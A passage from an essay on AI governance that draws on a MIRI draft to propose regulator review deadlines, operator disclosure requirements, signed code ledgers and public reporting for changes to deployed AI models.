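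The MIRI draft is a useful guide on speed because Scher and colleagues considered how fast digital developments spread. Under the draft, a state that faces a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A maintenance regulator might aim for two working days to object to a notice, ten days to decide on a harness change and thirty for new weights. If the regulator misses a deadline, a change that could raise capability should keep waiting, unlike a security patch. Operators will object, with some justification, that this rewards a slow regulator, but publishing the average waiting time would put some pressure on it to act faster.

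### What firms would have to disclose

For each change, the regulator would need the operator's description, classification and forecast, the test results, and the fingerprints of the files. The results should include tests that went badly and versions the operator chose not to release. Otherwise an operator could run a test ten times and submit the lowest score. A yearly summary would be far too slow. Nuclear operators have 24 months to report their changes, but that period would cover several generations of harness. A monthly list seems practical because most of it could come from the operator's release system.

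Some of this information is sensitive, because a detailed account of a classifier update would help attackers and the harness may be the company's most valuable trade secret. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which would let an inspector check later that nobody had rewritten the records, without reading everything at the time. He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is going on. This is based on American financial law, which requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts each quarter and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Collecting signatures takes little effort, though Scher doubts they would stop a highly competent cheat.

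The public needs much less information. A regulator could publish the number of changes in each class, the refusals with brief reasons, every use of the emergency route and each company's total change in capability from its first baseline. Operators would most like to keep the last figure private, because customers and competitors would read it as a ranking. But outsiders would need that figure to judge whether the changes had gone beyond maintenance.
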